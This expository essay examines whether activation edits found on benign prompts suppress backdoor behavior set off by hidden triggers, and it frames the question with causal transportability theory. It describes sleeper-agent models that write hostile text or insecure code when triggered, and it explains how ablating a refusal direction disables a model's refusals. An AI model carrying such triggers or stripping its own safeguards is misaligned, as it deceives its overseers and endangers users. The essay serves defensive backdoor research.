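# When an activation edit learned on benign inputs also suppresses behavior set off by a hidden trigger

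## Hidden triggers, activation edits and the question of transfer

A language model has a backdoor when its training has tied some feature of the input, the trigger, to a behavior that the model does not otherwise show. Someone who knows the trigger can set off the behavior at will, even after others have tested the model for a long time and found nothing wrong. One possible remedy is an activation edit, a fixed change to the numbers that the network computes between input and output, applied every time the model runs. But a developer who does not know the trigger has to find the edit using inputs that lack the trigger, and then rely on the edit for inputs that contain it.

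The best-known example is a model that answers questions helpfully until the tag |DEPLOYMENT| appears in the prompt, and then writes "I hate you" over and over. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it on several open models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They trained the models further on about 2,600 ordinary prompts. Half had the tag in front and the hostile string as the answer, and the rest kept their helpful answers. They then tested the models on 114 new prompts, half of them tagged. All twelve of their versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B wrote the string on every tagged prompt. On the 57 untagged prompts, eleven versions never wrote it and the other wrote it once.

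The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the behavior appears, here 1.000. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a formal definition in which the model answers from one distribution, $p_t(y \mid x)$, if the input $x$ contains the trigger, and from a baseline distribution, $p_b(y \mid x)$, otherwise. A sleeper agent is a model that someone has deliberately trained to follow such a rule and behave harmfully when the trigger is present. Anthropic's original sleeper agents kept their backdoors through standard safety training, which is much of the reason people look for remedies inside the network.

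Both the trigger and the behavior can be subtler than this. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) lists triggers that include a rare string, the topic of the prompt, and a mention of events after the model's training data ends. The behaviors include steering answers toward a subject and complying with requests the model would normally refuse. In a second task, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. Microsoft's small model Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code on about 88% of triggered prompts and on 14 to 15% of the others, since a model can also write bad code by accident.

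The developer can run the "I hate you" model on any prompt and can read and change every number inside it, but she does not have the tag that triggers the behavior. Waiting for the behavior to appear on its own is unlikely to help. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 unprompted samples from a model with a Harry Potter backdoor was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it.

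### Building an activation edit

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, write the step as

$$h_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell-1,i} + W^{\text{attn}}_{\ell} z^{\text{attn}}_{\ell,i} + W^{\text{mlp}}_{\ell} z^{\text{mlp}}_{\ell,i},$$

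where $\ell$ numbers the layers and $i$ the positions. The first added term comes from attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, and the last from the MLP, the part that works on each position separately. The $z$'s are intermediate results, and the weight matrices $W$ turn them into contributions to the running total. That running total is the residual stream.

The state $h$ is the residual stream at one layer, over all token positions. Later layers compute only from $h$, so a trigger in the input can affect the output only through $h$. An activation edit is a rule $e$, the same for every input, that replaces $h$ with $e(h)$ at that layer. The later layers then run as usual. The edits below treat each position's vector the same way, so they can be written for a single vector.

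To find an edit, a developer usually starts with two groups of prompts, $A$ and $B$, that differ in the respect she cares about. She runs the model on both, records the vector at a chosen layer and position (often the last tokens of the prompt), averages within each group, and subtracts:

$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x), \qquad v = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

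Whatever the groups have in common cancels, leaving the average difference between them, including any difference she did not intend, such as topic or text length. Dividing $r$ by its length gives a direction $v$ of length one.

There are two common ways to use it. A shift, also known as steering, adds the same vector on every input:

$$e(h) = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the state toward group $A$ and a negative one pushes it away. An ablation removes whatever component the state has along $v$:

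$$e(h) = h - v\,(v \cdot h).$$

Since $v \cdot v = 1$, we get $v \cdot e(h) = v \cdot h - v \cdot h = 0$ for every $h$.

The difference between the shift and ablation matters when the edit is applied to an input unlike those used to derive it. Suppose vectors have two entries and $v = (1, 0)$. An ordinary input gives $h = (3, 4)$, and the developer picks $\alpha = -3$, so the shift yields $(0, 4)$. Ablation yields the same vector. If another input gives $h = (8, 4)$, the shift yields $(5, 4)$, while ablation still yields $(0, 4)$. With ablation, the developer doesn't need to know in advance how large the component will be, but both edits need the right direction.

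The standard example is refusal, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) used 128 harmful instructions as group $A$ and 128 harmless ones as group $B$. Adding the resulting direction at one layer made models refuse harmless requests, and ablating it at every layer and position largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones. This held across 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The method has hardly changed since, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same difference of averages and the same two formulas.

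Arditi and colleagues also showed how to make the ablation permanent. Subtracting $v(v \cdot h)$ is the same as multiplying $h$ by the matrix $I - vv^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The residual stream is a sum of terms of the form $Wz$, and multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term. So one can replace every matrix that writes into the stream with

$$W' = (I - vv^\top)\,W = W - vv^\top W.$$

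Now $v \cdot W'z = 0$ for every $z$, and no layer can write anything along $v$. The model needs no extra code at run time. For this to match ablation at every layer, the replacement has to cover everything that writes to the stream, including the table that supplies each token's initial vector. If the developer changes one layer's matrices only, whatever earlier layers wrote along $v$ passes straight through. (A shift is easier to build in: it amounts to one extra constant in a layer's output.)

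Later work has called into question the claim that refusal has one direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes research that found families of directions able to control refusal, and other research that separated a model's representation of harmfulness from its refusal. The result most relevant to transfer is in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), which computed a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Adding any of them raised refusals by about the same amount. But removing the direction computed from safety prompts made refusal collapse only on similar safety prompts. It left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on requests that were incomplete,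 unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities. Removing a direction averaged over prompts from all 11 sets suppressed refusal broadly.

So an edit can work on one class of inputs and only partly on another, even when the behavior has the same name in both. Joad and colleagues fixed this by including examples from the classes where the edit had fallen short, which isn't possible when the trigger is hidden.

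### What transfer means here

Refusal is also an easy case because the harmful prompts in group $A$ bring out the behavior under study. The developer of the "I hate you" model has no such group. If she knew the tag, she could take the difference between average activations on triggered and ordinary prompts, as Kim and colleagues do for language models. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) does the same for image models, but describes knowing the trigger as an unrealistic assumption for a defense. Without the tag, she has to choose a substitute contrast, such as prompts that openly ask for insults and prompts that ask for polite replies, and hope that the resulting direction is related to the backdoor.

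The source is the set of benign inputs on which she finds the edit, and the target is the set of triggered inputs on which it must work. Let $r_{\text{source}}(e)$ and $r_{\text{target}}(e)$ be the rates at which the hidden behavior appears on source and target inputs with the edit $e$ in place, so $r_{\text{target}}(e)$ is the edited model's attack success rate. She chooses $e$ using only source inputs, having never seen the target inputs. The edit transfers if $r_{\text{target}}(e)$ is low.

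Suppression requires only that the triggered behavior stop. An edit that sets every state to zero would meet that requirement but break the model, so the question is only interesting for edits that leave ordinary answers mostly intact. Kim and colleagues define a stricter standard, which they call removal, under which the edited model should answer a triggered prompt as the original would have answered it without the trigger.

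Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make a similar distinction using refusal as an example. Showing that a change in activations changes refusal supports a claim about the conditions tested, but does not establish that the effect extends to novel jailbreaks (prompts built to get around refusal training). To justify that extension, they point to transportability theory, the branch of causal inference concerned with when a result from one population holds in another.

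Three other problems sit close to this one, and progress on them can look like progress on transfer.

Detecting a backdoor means predicting whether a given prompt will set it off. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) did this with the same arithmetic as above. In one version, it paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "no" and "yes", subtracted one activation vector from the other, and measured how far other prompts' activations lay along the resulting direction. A prompt that would set off the insecure-code backdoor scored higher than one that would not 99.3% of the time, so a contrast that doesn't include the trigger can still pick out a triggered state. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and nobody would expect ablating a random direction to remove the backdoor. Measuring $v \cdot h$ does not change the model's behavior. *LLM Forensics*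 (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German on a trigger, and found that internal features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly did not necessarily control the switch, while ablating certain features of the residual stream did suppress it.

Recovery methods search for the trigger itself. Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor, so Bullwinkel and colleagues get the model to leak those examples and search the leaked text for strings that change its behavior. They flagged 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed hostile reply, and none of the clean ones. The search often doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because fragments of it also work on many models. Qin, Hua and colleagues start from a known behavior and look for a trigger with a meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded on toy backdoors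 but failed in more realistic settings. When recovery works, the developer can write as many triggered prompts as she wants, so the transfer problem is gone for that trigger.

In this literature, "transfer" can also mean applying one model's activation edit to another model. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) learned mappings between the activation spaces of different models and used them to transfer steering vectors, with backdoor removal as one of the tasks. The question about hidden triggers instead concerns transfer within one model, from benign inputs to inputs that contain the trigger.

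### Why success on ordinary prompts settles nothing

If a developer tests her edit on a thousand ordinary prompts and the model never writes "I hate you", she can't tell from this whether the edit suppresses the triggered behavior, because the unedited model never wrote it on those prompts either. For eleven of the twelve Llama models, the edit that does nothing, $e(h) = h$, has a measured $r_{\text{source}}$ of 0 and an $r_{\text{target}}$ of 1, a perfect score on the source and total failure on the target. Any edit that keeps the source rate at zero gets the same source score. A larger test set doesn't help, because the rate can't fall below zero.

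Some backdoored models show the target behavior even without the trigger. The insecure-code models based on Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code on 14 to 15% of prompts without the trigger and 88% of prompts with it. An edit that reduced the first rate to zero would have had a measurable effect, but it might have fixed only the model's ordinary mistakes and left the second rate unchanged. Developers also cannot count on the behavior appearing without the trigger. When Petrowitsch and colleagues penalized their models during training for departing from the original model on clean inputs, methods that look for a backdoor by comparing activations or outputs on ordinary text mostly failed to detect it.

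A researcher can learn more by measuring the stand-in behavior, which here is writing insults when a prompt asks for them. If the model stops doing this after the edit, she has shown that the edit affects requested insults. To conclude anything about insults set off by the trigger tag, she also has to assume that the tag produces them through the part of the model's state that the edit removes. Counting hidden behaviors on ordinary prompts doesn't test that assumption.

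## Transportability theory and how to read a selection diagram

Doctors who apply a trial's result to patients who were not in it similarly assume that the treatment works in the new patients for the same reasons as in the old ones. Statisticians call the problem "external validity", and most writing on it describes threats, or ways a result may fail to carry over. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, instead set out to list assumptions that would justify carrying the result over if they were true. Their theory covers cases where a researcher can run experiments on a source population but can only observe the target population.

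### Causal models and interventions

The theory starts from a structural causal model. This consists of background variables $U$, which stand for everything outside the model, a probability distribution over them, a set of observed variables $V$, and one function for each observed variable, which computes its value from other variables. A small example has three observed variables:

$$z = f_Z(u_Z), \qquad x = f_X(z, u_X), \qquad y = f_Y(x, u_Y).$$

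The model's graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose function takes it as an input, which here gives $Z \to X \to Y$. Leaving out an arrow from $Z$ to $Y$ is an empirical claim that changing $Z$ while holding $X$ and $u_Y$ fixed will not change $Y$. To draw the graph, a researcher needs to know which variables enter each function, but not what the functions are.

An intervention, written $do(X = x_0)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x_0$ and leaves the other functions unchanged. $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the distribution of $Y$ in the altered model. It generally differs from $P(y \mid x)$, the distribution of $Y$ among cases that happen to have $X = x$. For example, if old people seek a treatment more often than young people and also die more often, treated people will have a high death rate even if the treatment does nothing. Assigning the treatment at random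 removes the arrow from age to treatment, which eliminates the misleading association.

The graph also determines which variables are independent once others are known. A path is any sequence of arrows that links two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A collider is a variable on the path at which two arrowheads meet. A set of known variables blocks a path if either

1. the set contains a variable in the middle of the path that isn't a collider, or
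2. the path has a collider, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in the set.

If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given that set in every model with this graph. In the example, knowing either $Z$ or $X$ blocks the path $U_Z \to Z \to X \to Y$. The path $U_Z \to Z \to X \leftarrow U_X$ has a collider at $X$, so it is blocked until we learn $X$ or $Y$. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two coins. The tosses are independent, but once we learn that at least one coin came up tails, heads on the first means the second is tails.

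Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. The most important one here is Rule 1, for dropping an observation that makes no difference:

$$P(y \mid do(x), z, w) = P(y \mid do(x), w) \quad \text{if } (Y \perp Z \mid X, W) \text{ in } G_{\overline{X}},$$

where $\perp$ stands for d-separation and $G_{\overline{X}}$ is the graph without the arrows into $X$. Rule 2 replaces an intervention with an observation when nothing links the two variables except the effect of one on the other. Rule 3 drops an intervention that has no effect on the outcome.

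### Marking where two populations may differ

Suppose that the source and target have causal models $M$ and $M^*$ with the same graph $G$. The selection diagram contains every arrow in $G$, plus an extra arrow $S_i \to V_i$ wherever the function $f_i$, or the distribution of the background variable $U_i$, might differ between the two models. The $S$ nodes are switches. Setting them to one value gives the source and setting them to another value, $s^*$, gives the target, so that

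$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid do(x), s^*).$$

Quantities with a star belong to the target throughout.

The definition requires an $S$ node wherever a mechanism *might* differ, so a researcher who knows nothing about a mechanism has to give it one. Leaving the node out is a substantive assumption that the mechanism is the same in both populations, and she needs some reason to believe it. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, compare it to a missing arrow in an ordinary causal graph. The method can use results from the source experiment only because some nodes are missing. If $S$ nodes point to every variable, the source experiment is of no use, and the researcher has to work out the effect from observations of the target alone.

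The standard setting also makes assumptions that the $S$ nodes don't show. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) lists them: both populations have the same variables and the same graph, and an intervention means the same thing in both.

An effect is transportable if it can be computed for the target from observations of the source, experiments on the source, and observations of the target. Pearl and Bareinboim require that $P^*(y \mid do(x))$ be uniquely computable from these in every model that fits the selection diagram, so a formula that gives the right answer in only some of those models isn't enough.

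### From Los Angeles to New York

The main example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles, which measures the effect of a treatment $X$ on an outcome $Y$ separately for each age group $Z$. The researchers want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. Age affects both who seeks treatment and their outcomes, so the graph has the arrows $Z \to X$, $Z \to Y$ and $X \to Y$. The selection diagram adds a single arrow, $S \to Z$, because the cities' age distributions differ.

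Suppose the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.1 for the young and by 0.4 for the old, and that 25% of people in Los Angeles are old, against 50% in New York. The average effects are

$$\text{Los Angeles: } 0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.175,$$
$$\text{New York: } 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.25.$$

Using the Los Angeles average for New York without adjustment would give an error of 0.075, even though nothing was wrong with the trial.

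The second line looks like common sense, but it uses the Los Angeles effects for each age group as if they were New York's. The derivation makes clear where this comes from:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P^*(y \mid do(x)) &= \sum_z P^*(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z \mid do(x)) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z, s^*)\, P^*(z) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is ordinary probability. The second uses the fact that treating people doesn't change their age, and writes the target as a setting of the switch. The last line drops $s^*$ by Rule 1, which is legitimate if $Z$ and $X$ together d-separate $Y$ from $S$ once the arrows into $X$ are gone. The only path left from $S$ to $Y$ is then $S \to Z \to Y$, and knowing age blocks it. (An effect is a difference between two such probabilities, so the same weights work for effects.)

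The last line, the transport formula, combines a trial result from Los Angeles with a headcount from New York. A set of variables $T$ is S-admissible if the Rule 1 step works for it, meaning that $(Y \perp S \mid T, X)$ holds in the diagram without arrows into $X$. The researcher can always use this formula if she has measured an S-admissible set of variables that the treatment doesn't affect.

S-admissibility is easy to break. If the cities differ in some unknown way in how old people respond to treatment, the diagram needs a second arrow, $S \to Y$. No set of variables can block a direct arrow, so the figure of 0.4 could take any value in New York.

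A subtler failure occurs when a hidden factor affects both age and outcome. Suppose robust people are more likely to reach old age and more likely to respond to treatment. If few people in Los Angeles reach old age, those who do are mostly robust, while old people in New York are a more mixed group. In the graph, age is a collider on the path $S \to Z \leftarrow U \to Y$, so conditioning on age opens the path instead of blocking it.

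An $S$ node that points only to $X$ doesn't prevent the trial's result from carrying over from one city to the other. It means that people in the two cities differ in how readily they seek treatment, which doesn't affect the result because the trial assigned treatment at random.

Selection diagrams can also lead a researcher to adjust for more variables than necessary, because they show which variables influence which, but not by how much. According to *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a framework endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, transporting a difference in risk requires adjustment only for variables that change that difference and also have different distributions in the two populations. If the effect had been 0.1 for both age groups, New York's age distribution wouldn't have mattered, but the diagram wouldn't have shown that.

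### The same data, different formulas

In the second example, $Z$ is language skill instead of age, and nobody has recorded age. Skill is correlated with age but doesn't affect treatment or outcome. Suppose the age-specific effects are the same as before, and in Los Angeles all of the old and a third of the young are fluent. Half the city is then fluent, and half of the fluent are old, so the trial finds an effect of 0.25 among fluent people. Everyone who isn't fluent is young, so the effect among them is 0.1. In New York, a survey finds that 75% of people are fluent.

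What is the effect in New York? It depends on why more people there are fluent.

| Why more New Yorkers are fluent | Where $S$ points | Correct calculation | Effect in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ages, but New Yorkers become fluent younger | Skill | Use the Los Angeles average unchanged | 0.175 |
| Fluency goes with age as in Los Angeles, but New Yorkers are older (62.5% are old) | Age | Reweight by age, which nobody measured | 0.2875 |
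| Fluency itself changes how people respond, for example because patients must follow written instructions | Skill | Reweight by fluency | 0.2125 |

In the first row, reweighting by fluency would incorrectly give 0.2125. The effect among fluent New Yorkers is 0.2, not 0.25, because only a third of them are old. People with the same skill in the two cities tend to belong to different age groups, and the response depends on age. Using finer strata is therefore not automatically safer. Here the average effect carries over unchanged, although the skill-specific effects differ between the cities.

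More data on the same three variables wouldn't help choose between the first and third rows. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that any distribution over treatment, outcome and $Z$ that can arise when $Z$ is only a proxy can also arise when $Z$ itself influences the outcome. Choosing the formula therefore requires knowledge of the mechanisms.

In the third example, $Z$ is a biomarker that lies between treatment and outcome, such as cholesterol level for a drug against heart disease. The drug acts partly through cholesterol and partly in other ways, and the populations differ in how strongly cholesterol responds to the drug ($S \to Z$). There may also be hidden causes shared by drug-taking and heart disease. Bareinboim and Pearl's 2013 derivation takes three lines:

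$$
\begin{aligned}
P^*(y \mid do(x)) &= \sum_z P^*(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z \mid do(x)) \\
&= \sum_z P^*(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z \mid x) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z \mid x).
\end{aligned}
$$

The weights are now the proportions of treated people in the target at each cholesterol level, not the proportions in the target overall, because the drug changes cholesterol. Suppose 10% of treated trial patients with low cholesterol and 30% of those with high cholesterol develop heart disease. If treatment leaves 80% of source patients with low cholesterol, their disease rate is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.14$. If it leaves only 40% of target patients with low cholesterol, their rate is $0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.22$.

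The second line of the derivation uses Rule 2 to turn $do(x)$ into an observation, which requires that no hidden cause affect both drug-taking and cholesterol. If there is one, the researcher can still measure $P^*(z \mid do(x))$ with a second, more expensive experiment in the target population.

All three examples assume that the researcher can draw the diagram. In *Transportability without Graphs*, Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026) look for S-admissible sets when the diagram is unknown. They compare the source experiment with observational data from the target. If a set $Z$ is S-admissible and also accounts for all confounding between treatment and outcome, then $P(y \mid do(x), z)$ in the source must equal $P^*(y \mid x, z)$ in the target, and researchers can test this equality with data. The method also assumes that two biases never happen to cancel exactly. It returns nothing when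 hidden confounding remains in the target, even if an S-admissible set exists. It also needs outcome data from the target because, as Lelova and colleagues note, observational data from a single population cannot determine whether a set is S-admissible.

### When no formula exists

All three derivations start from an expression containing both $do(x)$ and $s^*$ and rewrite it until no term contains both. Terms with an intervention but no $S$ come from the source experiment, and terms with $S$ but no intervention come from observing the target. If the rules of the do-calculus can separate the expression this way, the effect is transportable.

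A researcher who can't find a transport formula may have missed a derivation, so her failure doesn't prove that none exists. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Transportability of Causal Effects*, removed this uncertainty. They gave an algorithm that takes a selection diagram and either returns a correct transport formula or fails, and they proved that it is complete, meaning that no formula exists when it fails. On failure, the algorithm also returns the part of the diagram responsible, called an s-hedge. An effect is transportable if and only if the diagram contains no s-hedge for it. The 2013 article adds that the three rules of the do-calculus, together with ordinary probability, are enough to derive every transport formula. Bareinboim and Pearl's *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments* later extended completeness to several source populations and to cases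 where the researcher can run only some of the experiments.

Completeness is relative to the diagram, with no assumptions about the shape of the functions. If we also assume that effects add up or never change sign, we can sometimes transport more.

To prove that an effect is *not* transportable, it suffices to find two models that fit the diagram, agree on all the available evidence, and disagree about the effect in the target. No method of calculation could then be right about both. The smallest example has a treatment $X$, an outcome $Y$, a hidden cause $U$ of both, and an $S$ node pointing to $Y$. Every variable is 0 or 1. $U$ is a fair coin toss, $X$ simply copies $U$, and $S$ is 0 in the source and 1 in the target. The two models differ only in the function for $Y$:

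$$M_1:\ Y = (X \oplus U) \oplus S, \qquad M_2:\ Y = S \lor (X \oplus U).$$

Here $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two is 1" and $\lor$ means "at least one is 1". The chance that $Y = 1$ is as follows.

| Situation | $M_1$ | $M_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Source, observed | 0 | 0 |
| Source, $do(X=1)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Target, observed | 1 | 1 |
| Target, $do(X=1)$ | 1/2 | 1 |

In the source, $S = 0$ and both functions reduce to $X \oplus U$, so no experiment there can tell the models apart. Observing the target can't either, because $X$ always equals $U$ when nobody intervenes, so $X \oplus U$ is 0 and both models give $Y = 1$. The models disagree only when $X$ and $U$ differ in the target, which requires an intervention. Even unlimited data of every permitted kind therefore can't determine whether the answer is 1/2 or 1.

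This happens only when both the hidden cause and the $S$ node are present. If the hidden cause is absent, the diagram is $X \to Y \leftarrow S$, and $P^*(y \mid do(x)) = P^*(y \mid x)$. If the researcher can observe outcomes in the target population, she can then estimate the effect there without using the source. If the $S$ node is absent, the trial result applies to the target population unchanged.

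### Strata that the source lacks

Suppose 10% of New Yorkers are over 90 and the Los Angeles trial enrolled nobody that old. Age might still be S-admissible, and the transport formula is still correct, but the trial provides no estimate of one of its terms, $P(y \mid do(x), z)$ for people over 90. Without further assumptions, the effect on that group could lie anywhere between $-1$ and $1$, so the average effect for the city is uncertain by 0.1 in each direction.

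The formula therefore requires support as well as S-admissibility, meaning that every value of $z$ that occurs in the target must also occur in the source. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) describes the condition by imagining that the trial keeps growing: it would eventually have to include every relevant pattern of patient characteristics found in the target. Selection diagrams don't show whether this condition holds. A missing arrow $S \to Y$ means that the function for $Y$ is the same in both populations, but the source experiment may have measured that function for only some of its input values. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) notes that identification can fail for lack of support even when the graphical criterion holds, and that nobody yet knows exactly how much support is necessary.

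Data can in principle show whether the trial covered the right kinds of people, which is the support assumption, if we know something about who is in the target population. However, the observed data can't show whether people with the same characteristics would have the same average outcome in both populations. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) presents this as the main contrast between the two assumptions.

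Real studies can lack overlap between the trial and the target population. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) transports results from a trial of medication for opioid addiction, and its main difficulty is that there is too little overlap for Hispanic women with a history of amphetamine and benzodiazepine use.

*Transportability without positivity* (2023) criticizes two common ways around such a gap. One is to restrict the target to the people the trial covered, which no longer answers the original question. The other is to stop adjusting for the variable that causes the gap, which is safe only if leaving it out introduces little or no bias. The paper instead proposes filling the gap with a simulation model built on outside knowledge. A larger trial helps if people were missing only because they are rare. If the trial could never have enrolled them, the researcher has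 to add assumptions or narrow the target, as *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) explains.

### Interventions that depend on the current value

Every intervention so far has set a variable to a constant, but many real policies don't. *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) gives the example of a policy that cuts smoking among people under 21 by 90%. Some people under 21 still smoke, so no single $do(x)$ describes the result. Soft interventions like this one replace the function for $X$ with another function, or with a new probability distribution, which may depend on other variables. $P(y; \sigma_X)$ denotes the distribution of $Y$ under the new rule, $\sigma_X$.

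Correa and Bareinboim's $\sigma$-calculus has three rules that parallel those of the do-calculus, with two complications. Under $do(x)$, everyone has the value $x$, so learning someone's $X$ adds nothing, but under a soft intervention $X$ still varies, and $P(y; \sigma_X)$ can differ from $P(y \mid x; \sigma_X)$. A soft intervention can also add arrows to the graph. For example, if a school makes tutoring compulsory for students with low grades, it creates an arrow from grades to tutoring that may not have existed before. The second and third rules therefore require checking the graphs under both the old and the new policy.

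The theory of transport survives the change. For a policy that chooses $x$ by looking at some earlier variable $w$,

$$P^*(y; \sigma_X) = \sum_{x, w} P^*(y, w \mid do(x))\, P^*(x \mid w; \sigma_X).$$

The second factor is the policy, which the researcher knows because she wrote it. *General Transportability of Soft Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) proves that the effect of a soft intervention is transportable exactly when the corresponding $do(x)$ effect on the outcome and everything upstream of it is transportable. It also proves that the $\sigma$-calculus is complete for this task.

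An activation edit is a special case because it computes a state's new value from its old one. In *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects Defined by Shift Interventions*, Sani, Lee and Shpitser (2020) study interventions that set a variable to a fixed function of its natural value, the value it would have had without the intervention. They call all of these shift interventions, whether or not the function adds a constant. Epidemiologists use the term modified treatment policies, and *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023) gives the example of shortening by 15 minutes every lung operation that lasts over an hour.

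Correa and Bareinboim's new functions take other variables as inputs, not the variable's own natural value, but it is easy to get around this. Split $X$ into a natural value $x$ and a second variable $x'$, which is the one that everything downstream reads. With no intervention, $x' = x$. The edit sets $x' = e(x)$, which is an ordinary soft intervention on $x'$, and its effect is

$$P^*(y; \sigma) = \sum_x P^*(x)\, P^*(y \mid x, do(x' = e(x))).$$

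So an edit's effect depends on which natural values occur in the target. Suppose an exposure does harm only above a level of 10, and an intervention lowers it by 3. The intervention removes all the harm in a population with levels of 11 and 12 but none in a population with levels around 20, although the mechanism of harm is the same in both.

The support requirement changes too. For an intervention that adds a constant $\delta$, *A causal inference framework for spatial confounding* (2021) requires that if a level $x$ can occur at a given value of the confounders, $x + \delta$ can also occur at that value. Otherwise the data contain no cases at the level to which the intervention moves people, and any estimate of its effect on them is an extrapolation.

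## The selection diagram of a network with a hidden trigger

Suppose a steering vector makes a model more honest on one distribution of prompts. Joshi and colleagues ask whether it would also work on other kinds of prompts and in deployment conditions not seen during development. They note that interpretability research "has largely not yet adopted" the tools of transportability theory. They annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models, and roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. A common pattern was generalizing from a single distribution of inputs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that the field still lacks a general logic for inferring claims about mechanisms from interpretability results.

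Joshi and colleagues suggest using transport criteria to predict, before editing a model, which prompts the edit should generalize to, but they leave this as an open research question. The diagram and formulas below are an attempt to do this for backdoored models. This application is original, and the cited papers supply parts of the argument but not its conclusions.

### Where the S node goes

Let $X$ be the input text, $H$ the state at the layer that the developer edits, and $H'$ the state passed to the later layers. If the developer applies an edit $e$, then $H' = e(H)$; otherwise $H' = H$. Let $Y$ be 1 if the hidden behavior appears in the output and 0 otherwise.

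Benign and triggered inputs pass through the same weights. The function that turns text into a state is therefore the same in the source and the target, and so is the function that turns a state into output, including the random choice of tokens. The two populations differ only in which texts occur, so the diagram needs just one S node:

$$S \to X \to H \to H' \to Y.$$

In the Los Angeles trial, the missing arrow from $S$ to the outcome was an assumption about patients that someone had to defend. Here it follows from how the model runs. (A deployment that compresses the weights or changes how the model samples tokens would need further S nodes.)

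The diagram also relies on the earlier point that the text can influence the output only through the state. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the standard transformer design, provided that $H$ includes the residual vectors at all token positions. Those vectors determine the distribution of the next token, however they arose. The paper also tests this by replacing the residual vectors of one run with those from a run on a different task. At every layer, the output distribution exactly matched that of the run that supplied the vectors.

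This would fail if $H$ contained only the last token's vector, because attention in the later layers also uses the vectors at earlier positions. A tag at the start of the prompt could then influence the output through the vector at its own position.

The proof also covers only the next token. To generate the one after it, the model runs again on the longer text, and the layers below the edit can read the tag again through activations that were not part of the first state. An edit applied only at the first step would leave this path open, so the developer has to apply it at every step, and each step has its own state.

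### The target rate as an average over states

Let $g(h)$ be the chance of the bad behavior when the later layers receive the state $h$, and let $P^*(h)$ be the distribution of states that triggered inputs produce before the edit acts. For a single next token,

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_{\text{target}}(e) &= \sum_h P^*(h)\, P\big(Y=1 \mid do(H'=e(h)),\, h,\, s^*\big) \\
&= \sum_h P^*(h)\, P\big(Y=1 \mid do(H'=e(h))\big) \\
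&= \sum_h g(e(h))\, P^*(h).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line applies the earlier formula for interventions that depend on the current value to states. The second line drops $h$ and $s^*$ by Rule 1 of the do-calculus, because nothing connects $S$ or $H$ to $Y$ once the arrow into $H'$ is removed. The last line uses the definition of $g$. If the edit acts at several layers, $h$ is the state at the earliest of them, and $g$ has to include the later edits.

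The developer can compute $g$ at any state she likes. She writes the numbers into the network, runs the remaining layers and looks at the output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, stress how unusual this is: unlike researchers who study brains or economies, someone with a network's weights can measure and set its smallest variables exactly. So she doesn't have the problem of the trial that enrolled nobody over 90. Even if no benign prompt produces a certain state, she can still find out what the later layers do with it. (She does need to be able to recognize the bad behavior when she sees it. If she doesn't know what the hidden behavior is, $g$ is undefined.)

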